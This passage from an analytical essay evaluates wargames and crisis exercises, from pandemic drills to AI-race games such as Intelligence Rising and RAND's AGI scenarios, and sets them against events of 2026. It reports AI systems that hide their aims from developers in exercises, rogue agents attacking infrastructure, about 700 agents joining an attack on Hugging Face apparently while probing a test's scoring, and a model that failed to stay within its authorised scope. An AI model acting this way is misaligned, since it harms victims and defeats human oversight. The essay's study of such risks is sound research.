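Crimson Contagion, in August 2019, was larger, involving 19 American federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. According to HuffPost, the scenario had tourists spreading an influenza virus from China and forecasters expecting 110 million Americans to fall ill. The *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020), from the US Department of Health and Human Services, is unusually specific about money, authority and supplies.

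| Finding before Covid-19 | What happened in 2020 | Earlier action |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnus: social care might not cope if hospitals moved patients there | English hospitals sent about 25,000 people to care homes in a month, many of them untested | Officials began work on social care |
| Cygnus: ministers might need emergency changes to the law | Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in March | Officials had drafted a pandemic bill |
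| Crimson Contagion: the health department could not direct other departments | The federal disaster agency took over the lead in March | None in time |
| Crimson Contagion: the country could not make enough masks | Hospitals ran short and states bid against each other | None in time |
| Crimson Contagion: disaster relief money would probably not be available | The president's emergency declarations released it | None needed |

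The care home warning from Exercise Cygnus was correct but incomplete. Local officials in the exercise doubted that social care had enough capacity, but in 2020 patients discharged from hospital could also carry the virus into the homes. A government that responded to the warning by finding thousands of extra beds could still have spread the disease.

In the UK government's *About Exercise Cygnus*, ministers state that they accepted all 22 recommendations and took action on each, which could mean anything from holding a first meeting to finishing a plan. A document from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) matches the lessons to programmes of work that followed the exercise, but the inquiry heard that officials had completed well under half of the recommendations when the pandemic arrived. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away. Local government, which would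 have had to do much of the work, did not receive the lessons, according to Peters in *Lloyd*, a trade magazine article.

Vaguely worded recommendations made it easier to do little. Cygnus Reports' *Seven reports* examines several British health exercises and finds that participants correctly identified many of the main problems, but the lessons rarely came with a specific task or deadline. One report recommended a "review" of the capacity of treatment centres, which did not require adding any beds.

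The United States had almost no time to act on the lessons of Crimson Contagion. The exercise ended on 16 August 2019, and the official in charge signed his summary on 9 December. The Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) says that the country's disease control agency learned of the outbreak in China three weeks later, on 30 December. That was too little time to build a mask industry, but officials could have asked for money sooner. The health department had estimated that it would need over $10 billion as soon as a new pandemic virus appeared, and the first emergency package, of $8.3 billion, became law on 6 March 2020.

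The committee also found that experts had been warning about poor planning for decades, so having only three weeks excuses the failure to act on the exercise but not the failure to act on those earlier warnings. The exercise did give some officials useful practice. Government Technology reports that dozens of staff from Connecticut's health department took part and that many of them later led the state's response. They presumably knew their counterparts and the plans better as a result, although nobody has compared Connecticut's results with those of similar states that did not take part.

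### Can role-playing predict decisions?

Kesten Green and J. Scott Armstrong, whose research Mouat cites in defence of role-play, disguised conflicts whose outcomes they knew and tested which method best predicted what the parties had decided. In Green's 2002 study, participants read descriptions of six conflicts, including a nurses' pay dispute and a protest by Dutch artists who had occupied a museum, and chose from a short list of possible decisions. The participants were people using their own judgement, experts in game theory, and role-players who negotiated as the parties until they reached a decision.

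| Method | People | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement | 290 | 207 | 28% |
| Game theorists | 21 | 99 | 37% |
| Role-playing | 933 | 158 | 64% |

In a later study with nine conflicts, Green and Armstrong asked people to think carefully about how each party would see the situation. Naval postgraduate students who did this were right 31% of the time and less experienced students 33%, compared with 28% for guessing. Groups of students who acted out the same conflicts were right 60% of the time. Apparently the players have to respond to each other, much as Schelling had argued, and not just imagine the other side's position.

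The evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts suggests, because one study covered only six conflicts and the other nine, and some appeared in both. The researchers also knew the outcomes when they chose the cases and wrote the role descriptions, so they could have unintentionally included details that hinted at what happened. Game theorists objected that the study had tested their quick judgements, not game theory, since they had only a brief description and no data to build a proper model.

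The averages also hide large differences between conflicts. Fewer than a third of the role-playing groups predicted the outcome of the artists' protest. If every group had a 64% chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority of five groups would be right about 75% of the time. But if a particular conflict misleads most groups, as this one did, running more groups makes the wrong answer look more certain.

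These are still the best experiments on the subject, and they give a reason to prefer role-playing to asking experts what a rival will do. They apply most directly to disputes with known parties and a few obvious options. A crisis over transformative AI might have neither, and a researcher listing the options could leave out what the parties would do.

### When people mistake an exercise for reality

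On 9 November 1979, the headquarters of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, mistakenly sent out a recording of a simulated missile attack meant for training. Fighter aircraft took off in response. *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, published in Eurasia Review, cites a diplomatic account from the time that says other checks exposed the error in less than six minutes. None of the aircraft carried nuclear weapons, and no strategic nuclear unit raised its alert level. The Air Force afterwards built a testing site separate from the live warning system.

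Outsiders can also misread an exercise. In November 1983, a few months after Proud Prophet, NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer, and Soviet forces took unusual steps to prepare for war. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real*, by Jones, Blanton and Harper, presents an American intelligence review that described relations with the Soviet Union at the time as on a "hair trigger". According to Eurasia Review, the reviewers were unsure how far the fear of an attack had spread among Soviet leaders, and historians still disagree about it. Warning the other side beforehand reduces this danger, but that is difficult when the exercise itself is secret.

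Event 201 had the opposite problem, because its organisers had put videos of it online. When a real coronavirus appeared within three months, people shared clips from the exercise as supposed proof that the organisers had foreseen the pandemic or even planned it. In January 2020 the Johns Hopkins centre had to explain that it had made no prediction. One of the exercise's recommendations had been to fight false information. Cygnus attracted suspicion because the government withheld its report until late 2020, so more secrecy would probably not have helped Event 201.

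### The games people remember

Event 201 became famous because a coronavirus pandemic followed it. Suppose that agencies run 200 exercises, each about a different disaster with a 2% chance of happening soon afterwards. About four will look prophetic by luck alone, and the chance that none will is less than 2%. People will write about those four and forget the rest. Nobody keeps a complete list of past exercises and their findings, so we can't calculate how often the findings are right.

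Luck is a better explanation when an exercise's scenario resembles a later disaster than when the exercise finds a weakness that the disaster then exposes. The participants in Crimson Contagion prepared for the wrong virus but still learned that the country couldn't make enough masks, because that was already true in 2019 and would have mattered in almost any severe pandemic. The same goes for the missing plans in Britain. Organisers could confirm these findings immediately, as with the shortage of ships in Grierson's game, whereas a prediction about how a war will end can't be confirmed until the war is fought. Some caution is still needed, since nearly every exercise finds that coordination was poor, and it nearly always is in a real disaster.

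Whether officials acted seems to have depended more on cost and timing than on the quality of the warning. Drafting a pandemic bill took a few lawyers, and the bill was ready when ministers wanted it. Mask factories needed money years ahead, for a disease that might not come. Large sums tended to follow real scares, such as the anthrax letters. Pulse Uganda's *Before Virus Outbreak, a Cascade of Warnings Went Unheeded* reports that Congress provided $5.4 billion during the 2014 Ebola outbreak, and that some of it supported the office that later ran Crimson Contagion. The SIGMA games faced a worse obstacle than cost, because the officials who received their results already favoured a policy that the results contradicted.

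## Games that simulate an AI race

Games about an AI race depend on their umpires even more than the SIGMA games did, because no AI race has ended yet and umpires have few real cases to consult. The best-documented is Intelligence Rising, in which players run governments and technology companies that compete to build transformative AI. A session lasts four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025).

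### From role-play to a game with rules

In July 2017 Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, joined a three-person role-play about the future of AI at an Oxford research institute. The centre says the role-play "did not end well". Over the next two years he and his colleagues ran more than 30 such events, for groups of 3 to 70 people. *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) describes how the players chose their own roles and could attempt almost anything, while the facilitator decided what happened.

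In one Cambridge game, three people played the presidents of the United States, China and the European Union. The game ended in 2035, with unemployment at 17.1% and most of the population content to live with a universal basic income. China was about to settle 10,000 people on Mars. Someone had built AGI, and insiders' confidence in its safety ranged from 25% to 75%.

Because such varied games were hard to compare, Avin and a larger group wrote a research version with fixed roles and rules at a five-day workshop in 2019. Its eight players form four teams. The American and Chinese teams each have a president and a defence chief, while Alphabet (Google's parent company) and Tencent each have a chief executive and a head of AI research. The companies have since changed, and by 2025 they included OpenAI and DeepSeek.

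Each team has a budget, units of "talent" that represent AI researchers, and three kinds of power: hard (military force), soft (persuasion and legislation) and cyber. Teams assign talent to a technology tree, a chart on which each discovery unlocks later ones. The tree ends with AGI and "comprehensive AI services" (CAIS), a collection of specialised systems that together could do about as much as an AGI.

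### One turn

A round covers two years of the story and takes about half an hour to play. *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the set of slides that introduces the game to players, explains the basic steps. An early round might go like this for the Alphabet team, with invented starting numbers and moves:

1. The teams negotiate. The American team asks Alphabet to keep its best models out of China, and the Chinese team proposes a joint safety programme.
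2. Each team chooses two actions without knowing what the others have chosen, and at least one must be public. Alphabet publicly spends money on recruiting researchers and secretly uses cyber power to protect its servers. China publicly promotes its safety programme and secretly tries to steal Alphabet's research.
3. Alphabet assigns its four units of talent, three to a general language model and one to safety research.
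4. The facilitator resolves everything at once. Each unit of talent earns one six-sided die, and a 5 or 6 is a success.
5. The facilitator describes the new state of the world and adjusts the scores, including a shared score for global stability.

If one success is enough, *n* dice succeed with probability 1 − (2/3)^n, so Alphabet's three dice give it a 70% chance of getting its language model. Success brings another unit of talent and unlocks a product that adds to the budget and a propaganda tool that adds soft power. In the next round, Alphabet can put four dice into a further discovery, with an 80% chance of success, and still leave one on safety. The rules themselves therefore create an amplifying loop, in which successful research attracts researchers who speed up further research.

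### How a game ends

A team wins if it safely develops AGI or CAIS, or if its budget or one of its powers stays three points ahead of the next highest for a full turn. Everyone loses if global stability reaches zero, or if someone builds a transformative system without adequate safety measures. The facilitator can settle whether a system is safe by rolling a die, and earlier safety research improves the odds.

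In one online game, the American and Chinese teams spent six years of game time negotiating an agreement to stop most research into new AI capabilities. Each government was to police its own company, but companies that no player controlled continued their research. China secretly built up its cyber power and came close to a winning lead. To prevent that, the American team knowingly let Alphabet break the agreement and work on cyber weapons.

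Alphabet went further and openly started developing AGI. The American team had already used both its actions for that turn and had about two minutes to think of another response. China attacked Alphabet's headquarters and servers, which left the company with a single die to roll for AGI, and the attempt failed. America responded with nuclear weapons, and China eventually built safe AI services and used them to rule the world. One of the American players later said he was unnerved by how easily he had traded cooperation for a slim chance of winning.

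### What the facilitators learned from 43 games

*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025; first version 2024) draws on 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in all. The company teams generally started to race. They stressed safety when they spoke to governments, but often gave it a lower priority in their own plans. Government teams made policy slowly, mostly in reaction to events, and struggled to align their companies' interests with the country's.

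Good outcomes depended heavily on cooperation, which was difficult and usually had to be imposed from the top. Teams reached international agreements, but these did not always hold. Cybersecurity was also critical, because a research lead is worth much less if rivals can steal the results.

According to Axios, governments in the game that believed they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI, and the game's developers had become more concerned about this over time. Players also faced problems such as misinformation and bias long before anyone built very powerful AI. Unexpected crises could completely change the course of a game.

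### How reliable the patterns are

To identify these patterns, a specialist in expert elicitation asked Intelligence Rising's three senior facilitators a structured set of questions about their experience. This is a sensible way to use their knowledge, because no player has seen anywhere near 43 games. But the facilitators had also helped design the game and judged the players' moves. A facilitator who believes racing is dangerous will tend to lower the stability score when players race, and may later report that racing was destabilising.

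TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes such a ruling at a session in Paris for 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. After the American team blocked all chip exports to China, the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are. He may well be right, but another expert might think that an invasion would do China too much harm whether or not it could buy the chips. Players in that expert's game would have learned something different about export controls.

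The questions also affected the answers. One asked which insights "need to be communicated" to decision-makers, which asks for lessons rather than a count of what happened. When facilitators say that companies "often" gave safety a low priority, they could mean in 25 games or in 40. They are also likely to remember a game with a nuclear war better than one with cautious regulation. CSER says that one purpose of the game is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, and a session in which little went wrong would not serve that purpose well.

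The developers' growing concern about military action could reflect more aggressive play. It could also reflect a change in both players and facilitators, who may have come to the games expecting more hostility after the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, halfway through the period. An outsider could investigate this by classifying each team's moves without knowing when the game took place. The organisers already survey players before and after sessions and observe them during play, so some of the data for such a study exists.

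### Tsunami and the exercises behind AI 2027

RAND's game Tsunami is about how AGI affects relations between countries. Players explore the decisions of national leaders who must develop AGI and fit it into their societies while dealing with economic, military and cultural problems. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) presents lessons on how nations might behave during the development and deployment of AGI, and on how to design games about such issues. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of Artificial General Intelligence started the work on its own initiative and paid for it with operating income and philanthropic gifts.

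Its subject fills a gap left by Intelligence Rising, which usually stops at about the moment a team succeeds in building transformative AI, so its players have little reason to think about what comes next. But a government that has AGI still has to decide who may use it, what to do about people who lose their jobs, and how much to share with its allies. If leaders expect those problems to be severe, they may be less eager to build AGI first, and a game that ends when it is built can't show this.

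The AI Futures Project also ran tabletop exercises while preparing its scenario, *AI 2027*. A teaching guide to the scenario repeats its writers' own figures of roughly 25 exercises and feedback from more than 100 people. These figures indicate how much work the writers say they did, but give very little information about what happened in the games.

In this group's game, people play the AI systems as well as the governments and companies. Someone playing an AI can therefore hide its aims from its developers, whereas in Intelligence Rising a die roll largely determines the danger from a finished system. The drawback is that a few people represent all the world's AI. A company may run thousands or millions of copies of a model with different instructions, and those copies might disagree with one another, so a single player will find it much easier to carry out a secret plan than they would.

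The written scenario has two endings, one in which the race continues and AI destroys humanity, and one in which the leading American company slows down and people keep control. Its writers chose these endings, so the endings don't show how often the exercises finished either way. Agreement between the exercises and the scenario is also weak evidence for either, because the exercises helped shape the scenario, and later games that start from it will tend to reach similar outcomes.

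### Patterns that the rules could produce

A designer can test whether a rule causes a pattern by changing the rule and running the game again. The table lists a suggested change for each of four patterns in Intelligence Rising.

| Pattern | Rule that could cause it | Change that would test this |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances quickly | The technology tree is short enough to finish | Double the number of steps |
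| Teams race | A rival's victory counts as a defeat | Let teams win together |
| Governments react late | Each team has two actions every two years | Give governments six |
| Agreements fail | Companies without a player keep researching | Let agreements bind them |

Suppose AGI is four discoveries away and a team rolls four dice each round to try to make one discovery. Its chance of reaching AGI within six rounds, or twelve years, is 90%. If AGI were seven discoveries away, the same team couldn't reach it in six rounds. The designer therefore chooses the speed of progress, and players who leave with the impression that transformative AI could arrive within a decade got it from the designer's assumptions. Avin and colleagues say that they compressed the timeline partly because nobody can realistically role-play the politics of 2050 or 2100, and that they point out this bias in every debrief.

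The scoring rule affects how hard teams race. For example, a team might have to choose between deploying an AGI now, with a 70% chance that it is safe, and spending another round on testing to raise that chance to 90%. A rival might finish first during that round, with probability *q*. If the team cares only about winning, waiting is worthwhile when 0.9 × (1 − *q*) is more than 0.7, so *q* has to be below 22%. If the team instead values a safe victory by the rival half as much as its own, and the rival's system also has a 70% chance of being safe, waiting is worthwhile as long as *q* is below 36%. Under the official rules, a player loses equally whether a rival succeeds safely or the world ends, which corresponds to maximum enmity in Armstrong's race model.

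This rule isn't the only cause of racing, though. CSER's history of the game indicates that the designers added victory conditions after the version described in Avin et al. (2020). In almost all of those earlier games, players already put as many resources as they could into ever more advanced AI, even when its value was unclear and earlier advances had caused trouble. The technology tree may have encouraged this by showing players discoveries they could unlock. The later instructions go further by requiring teams to assign all their talent every turn, so a team can move researchers to safety work but can't leave them idle.

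The evidence that governments are slow is weaker. In the online game, the American team failed to stop Alphabet because it had no actions left, so we can infer little from this about how fast a president could act. The designers limited actions to make attention scarce, as it is in real governments, but the limit of two is arbitrary. A government that negotiates a treaty and defends its networks has no actions left to regulate its own companies, so the rules almost guarantee that it will neglect something.

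Results from two games with quite different rules suggest that people become more willing to take risks when they believe the first to succeed will gain a lasting advantage. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on RAND crisis exercises in which all the participants advised the American government. Those who saw an advantage in reaching AGI first urged a more aggressive response, even though the exercises had no technology tree or winning score. The behaviour of teams that fell behind in Intelligence Rising fits the same pattern. Players of both games probably come from overlapping circles of officials and AI specialists, so the two results are less independent than they look. A government could still examine its belief in a lasting first-mover advantage before acting on it.

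### The games and the events of 2026

The facilitators finished their last game in July 2024, so they could not have adjusted the patterns to fit the events of 2026. Those events are therefore a fair test of the patterns, although a match is stronger evidence when an ordinary observer wouldn't have expected the pattern.

Real events partly fit the pattern of cooperation from the top. After a meeting between presidents Trump and Xi, the United States announced on 25 September that the two countries would set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). No company could have arranged this, but the two governments agreed to talk, whereas the teams in the online game agreed to stop research. The White House accord, signed four days later, also came from the top, but it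 was voluntary and imposed no requirements.

In practice, the demand for restraint came from the companies, which the games gave little reason to expect. In the online game, the American government wanted a halt and an American company broke it. But when Dario Amodei called for a slower pace on 12 September, Sam Altman agreed and Elon Musk wrote that Amodei was right, according to Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026). OpenAI had already asked for mandatory national rules. Trump, however, vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press's *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026).

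A sceptic could say that this is what the facilitators saw, with companies telling governments how much they care about safety while doing something else in private. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause supports that view. OpenAI's conduct in September is harder to dismiss, since it paused training and then shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). OpenAI gave something up by making these decisions, but it made them after its own agents had caused serious incidents. They are therefore better evidence that companies respond to such incidents than that they would hold back without them.

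Governments were also reactive in 2026. The incident channel and the accord came about eleven weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, though other causes may have mattered more. This match is weak evidence for the game's accuracy, because most people expect governments to regulate new technology late. The game's two-year rounds also can't distinguish a response in eleven weeks from one in eighteen months, although the difference could decide whether a warning is useful.

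The most specific of the patterns is that governments sometimes use force to stop a rival from deploying radically transformative AI. No government is known to have attacked a rival's AI laboratory for this reason, but events in 2026 have not tested the pattern, because no state has publicly claimed that a rival was about to deploy such a system. If a crisis of that kind ended peacefully, it would count against the facilitators' warning but wouldn't refute it, since they don't say that governments always use force.

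Cybersecurity proved as important as the facilitators had said. In Intelligence Rising, a team decides to use cyber power against a rival, but nobody at OpenAI ordered the July attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 of the company's agents took part, according to AFP's *Nearly 700 AI agents coordinated Hugging Face attack says report* (2026). A facilitator could add this to the game with one inject. In the second round, a company would learn that its own agents broke into another firm a week ago and have to decide whom to tell before the other teams found out.

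## Crisis exercises for officials

By spring 2025, RAND had begun running short exercises about AGI in which officials and analysts learn of a break-in by AI agents before anyone can tell them that agents were responsible. A real government would probably be in the same position. Unlike in Intelligence Rising, all the participants advise the same leader. The researchers record what the participants wish they had known, built or planned beforehand.

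### The Day After method

RAND used the format in the early 1990s to study the spread of nuclear weapons after the Cold War. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, describe exercises with more than 200 people from the US government, the armed forces, Congress, research organisations and the press. Groups of 6 to 12 advised an imaginary president in three steps:

1. "The Day Of": a crisis begins, for example because a new nuclear power threatens to use its weapons.
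2. "The Day After": someone has used a nuclear weapon.
3. "The Day Before": the group goes back months or years and considers what would make such a crisis less likely or less harmful.

The group wrote the president a memo after each step. Millot and colleagues had considered having a second team play the other country, but they worried that each game would then take a different course, making the groups' policies hard to compare. They therefore did without the live opponent that Schelling valued. They claimed to have uncovered the main schools of thought in Washington, but not that their findings had statistical relevance.

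The groups' options for the former Soviet arsenal hold up well. They thought Russia might take all the weapons, the republics might share control, or several republics might become nuclear powers. They also saw that Ukraine might ask for American security guarantees before giving up its share. By 1996 Russia had all the weapons, and Ukraine had asked for guarantees and received weaker "assurances". However, governments were already negotiating over these options when the study came out, so the groups didn't need much foresight to list them.

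RAND runs the AGI version on its Infinite Potential platform. A session takes two hours and usually has 10 to 16 players, who often play the principals of the US National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in an emergency. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months ahead in a world that otherwise resembles the present. An expert briefs the players, they argue about what to recommend, and the crisis usually gets worse in a second turn. Only some sessions include the "Day Before" step.

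Notetakers listen for key issues, which are the judgements the players' advice depends on, such as who carried out an attack. They also listen for capabilities the players wish the government had, and for playbooks, which are response plans the players wish someone had already written.

Smith and colleagues think the American government is unlikely to deal with AGI's effects mainly by making policy in advance, because those effects could be so large and their form is so uncertain. Policy will more probably develop through crises, so RAND chose this approach to prepare officials for them. The history of pandemic spending supports this expectation. But officials who practise only for the aftermath may neglect rules that could prevent the crisis, which is a good reason to make the "Day Before" step compulsory.

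The exercises take few enough resources to repeat often. In October 2025 Girven, who works on the platform, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations.

### Robot Insurgency

In the first turn of the Robot Insurgency scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed.

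| Suspected attacker | Preferred response | China's part in it |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Welcome partner |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents spreading | Essential partner |

The United States could hardly mobilise against China near Taiwan while asking for its help with a global shutdown. Players in all four runs therefore asked for faster ways to establish who or what had attacked. They also looked for measures that made sense whoever or whatever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening military communications against attack.

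In the second turn, the players learned that the AI agents behind the attack had spread through the world's digital systems and begun taking over factories. The agents did not communicate, and nobody knew their aims. All four groups now considered cooperation with China vital and wanted a prearranged back channel to Beijing. They also wanted to attack the agents, and their proposals ranged from cutting off one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. Players in two runs discussed what to tell the public and disagreed about whether civilians should destroy dangerous machines themselves.

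Players in only one run pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised the networks the government needed to coordinate any of this. Smith and his co-authors still included the point in their list of needs.

An invented example shows how much attribution could be worth. The scores run from 0 to 100, and only two culprits are possible.

| Response | If China did it | If AI agents did it |
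|---|---|---|
| Confront China | 80 | 0 |
| Work with China | 10 | 80 |
| Only strengthen defences | 50 | 50 |

If *p* is the probability that China did it, confronting China has an expected score of 80*p*, working with China 80 − 70*p*, and strengthening defences 50. Without more information, a government that maximises its expected score should work with China when *p* is below 43%, confront it when *p* is above 62.5%, and only strengthen its defences in between. Perfect attribution would let the government score 80 every time. This would raise its expected score by 30 points when *p* is 50%, but by only 8 when *p* is 90%, because confronting China already has an expected score of 72. If attribution takes a week, the damage done in that week reduces the gain.

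Exercise writers influence *p* through the clues they put in the briefing. RAND's writers did not identify the culprit and included suspects who would warrant opposite responses, which gave players strong reasons to ask for attribution.

The request is also an old one. Molander, Riddile and Wilson (1996), in *Strategic Information Warfare*, report on six Day After exercises about cyberattacks that RAND ran for the Defense Department in 1995. Those exercises had already shown that the United States might not know when an attack was under way or who was attacking. The 1995 players broadly agreed that shutting down an infrastructure would not be an effective defence, and some doubted that anyone could do it during a crisis. But in 2025, players in all four runs wanted to shut down machines that the agents might have infected. The scenarios could explain the difference, since the attacker in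 1995 was Iran and a shutdown is more effective against something that spreads by itself.

Seventeen of the 50 people who took part in Robot Insurgency were current or former government officials. In one run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts. The results therefore partly reflect what think-tank researchers expect cabinet members to want.

### The other scenarios

| Scenario | Runs | First turn | Second turn |
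|---|---|---|---|
| Two Moonshots | 6 | China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within a year | An American company claims to have AGI and asks for government support |
| Cyber Surprise | 6 | A Chinese AI system closes the security holes that American spies rely on | Cyberattacks of uncertain origin hit the United States and Taiwan |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | An AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while states and other groups race to acquire similar weapons | (part of the same crisis) |
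| Societal Warfare | 7 | China exploits American anger about AI and lost jobs | The campaign escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure |

In Two Moonshots, Predd, Chessen and Smith found that players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Players who stressed the danger to humanity would give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with Beijing. All the players had the same briefing, so their disagreement came partly from their beliefs about safety. A government could examine those beliefs in advance, along with the supposed advantage of being first.

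*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise* describes a "striking willingness to escalate" among the players of Cyber Surprise. Many wanted to sabotage the Chinese AI system, or to use America's remaining access to Chinese networks before it disappeared, and some suggested stealing the model. They could justify this without knowing who had launched the cyberattacks, because the AI system was Chinese either way. Officials who call attribution essential may still act without it if they think they will lose their chance by waiting. But the scenario encouraged players to escalate by making American access disappear, and nobody played a Chinese government that could retaliate.

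Shenk, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, report that the 119 participants debated whether AI transforms biological threats or only multiplies existing ones, and whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. This recommendation is easier to accept than most because the same system would help detect natural epidemics even if no AI ever designed a virus.

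The findings from Societal Warfare need more caution. In *Insights from the Societal Warfare Games*, Arnold, Smith and colleagues (2026) report that players found hostile stories succeed because their audience already distrusts the government and AI companies, not because the stories are convincing. But the players were acting as the president's advisers, and their two-hour discussion can't establish why propaganda works on the public. The claim may be right, but studies of actual propaganda would be much better evidence. The finding that players had difficulty deciding who was behind the campaign is better supported, because the researchers could watch it happen.

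RAND has also published two syntheses of 26 games each. One of them, *Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Shenk, Smith and colleagues, 2026), covers the Economic Crisis and the Business and Civil Society scenarios, which RAND ran between April 2025 and May 2026. Players in nearly every game warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining and unemployment programmes could respond. They also warned that mass unemployment would cut income tax revenue just as people needed more public spending. One recommendation is emergency spending that legislators approve in advance and that starts when job losses cross a threshold, the kind of trigger adaptive planners use.

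RAND's other synthesis covers June 2025 to February 2026 and five scenarios: Business and Civil Society (also in the first synthesis), Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and two about energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. Some games may appear in both syntheses, so adding the two counts to get 52 could count games twice. If the second synthesis includes at least one game from each scenario, up to 22 games could be in both, leaving as few as 30 different games.

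For the economic synthesis, researchers used an internal AI tool to combine the notes, then reviewed the results for accuracy and completeness. A reviewer can easily check that a stated finding appears in the notes, but must reread all of them to find what the tool left out. RAND could have two analysts summarise a few games without the tool and publish how their summaries differ from the tool's.

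### Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, ran table-top exercises for three European governments. Each country had one session, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues report on the sessions in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026).

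The story is about FlowGPT, a fictional AI model whose developer has public funding. Criminals begin using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, ministers can pressure the developer. In the second, an equally capable open-weight model with few safety constraints appears. Anyone can run a copy, so pressuring FlowGPT's developer no longer solves the problem.

Participants spent time debating whether they faced a national crisis or a routine problem instead of responding to it, so they wanted governments to agree on thresholds beforehand. They could not independently assess the model and relied on what its developer told them. One proposed remedy was to make public funding and government contracts conditional on developers sharing such information. Acting against the developer was also awkward, because ministers would have to admit that they had backed a dangerous product and would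 damage a company they considered a national asset.

American players in Robot Insurgency asked whether China was involved, while European players in FlowGPT worried about acting against a company they had funded. Each group was reacting to a different scenario, so these responses don't establish a difference between Washington and Europe. RAND could test for one by giving Robot Insurgency to European officials and FlowGPT to American officials, with an American company as the developer.

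### Comparing the exercises with the attack on Hugging Face

The July 2026 attack came a little over a year after the first Robot Insurgency run. It was far less serious than the fictional attack, but in both cases the victim didn't know at first that AI agents were responsible. OpenAI identified its own agents as probably responsible a week after the attack ended, when Hugging Face had already made it public.

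RAND's players were right that the victim might not know what had attacked it. Attribution also happened to take about as long as in the exercise, where a week passes between turns. But the company that ran the agents identified the attacker, not government investigators. The Robot Insurgency players had been unsure whether the government should build its own team to analyse AI attacks or rely on a partnership with AI companies. This case favours the partnership, or a simple legal duty on AI companies to search their records as soon as someone reports an attack.

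Such a duty would not help if the attacker were running a stolen or open-weight model, because no cooperative company would have the records. The government would then need its own investigators. The second turn of the FlowGPT exercise points to a similar problem, and its first turn fits the July attack better than Robot Insurgency does. On 1 July, ten days before the attack began, RAND published the European officials' complaint about depending on developers for information.

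The attack did not test the main claim, that the right response depends on who is guilty. Nobody died, and no government is known to have considered retaliating against another state. Hugging Face had to secure its systems whoever the intruder was. Attribution mattered most in practice to OpenAI, which could stop the agents once it knew they were its own.

The players seem right to want to understand a rogue agent's motives. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that the agents seemed to have been trying mainly to learn how their test's scoring system worked. That explanation came 37 days after OpenAI identified the agents, even though METR had their messages to study. Advisers with a week to choose between negotiating with an agent and attacking it could not wait that long.

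### What the players' wishes are evidence of

The exercises are good evidence of what informed people would ask for in the first hours of such a crisis, and anyone who writes briefings for ministers can use the list of requests immediately. The exercises are much weaker evidence that these measures would work. For example, an electromagnetic pulse could disable a data centre running rogue agents, but it could also disable a nearby hospital, and no expert had to estimate which effect would be larger.

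The Robot Insurgency report lists seven main capabilities and five playbooks, but players could ask for one without giving up another. Organisers would learn much more about priorities if they gave players a fixed budget to divide. Some items aren't explicit requests, because notetakers also record capabilities that the discussion only implied.

The need for governments to be able to assess advanced AI without relying on its developers comes up in nearly every scenario and in all three European sessions. Another RAND study, Hodgson, Horton and Malone (2025), *Facing the Artificial Intelligence–Cyber Nexus*, also recommends more AI expertise in government. The agreement is encouraging, but RAND was involved in all of this work, and the exercises favour this result because the organisers withhold information about an AI system and then ask the players what they were missing.

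Smith and his co-authors plan a better test in later runs, where some players may already be able to analyse and attribute the cyberattack, to see whether this ability helps. If groups that learn who was responsible on the first day still can't agree on a response, slow attribution was not their main problem.

Because the second turn of Robot Insurgency is prepared in advance, players who recommend confronting China in the first turn never have to deal with the war they might have started. They simply learn a week later that AI agents were to blame. By the British handbook's definition, an exercise whose events don't depend on the players' decisions isn't a wargame. The players also never experience the danger of punishing the wrong country, which is the best argument for investing in attribution. RAND could add a few sessions in which a second team plays Beijing. These would be harder to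 compare, as Millot and colleagues feared, but the players would find out what their recommendations might provoke.

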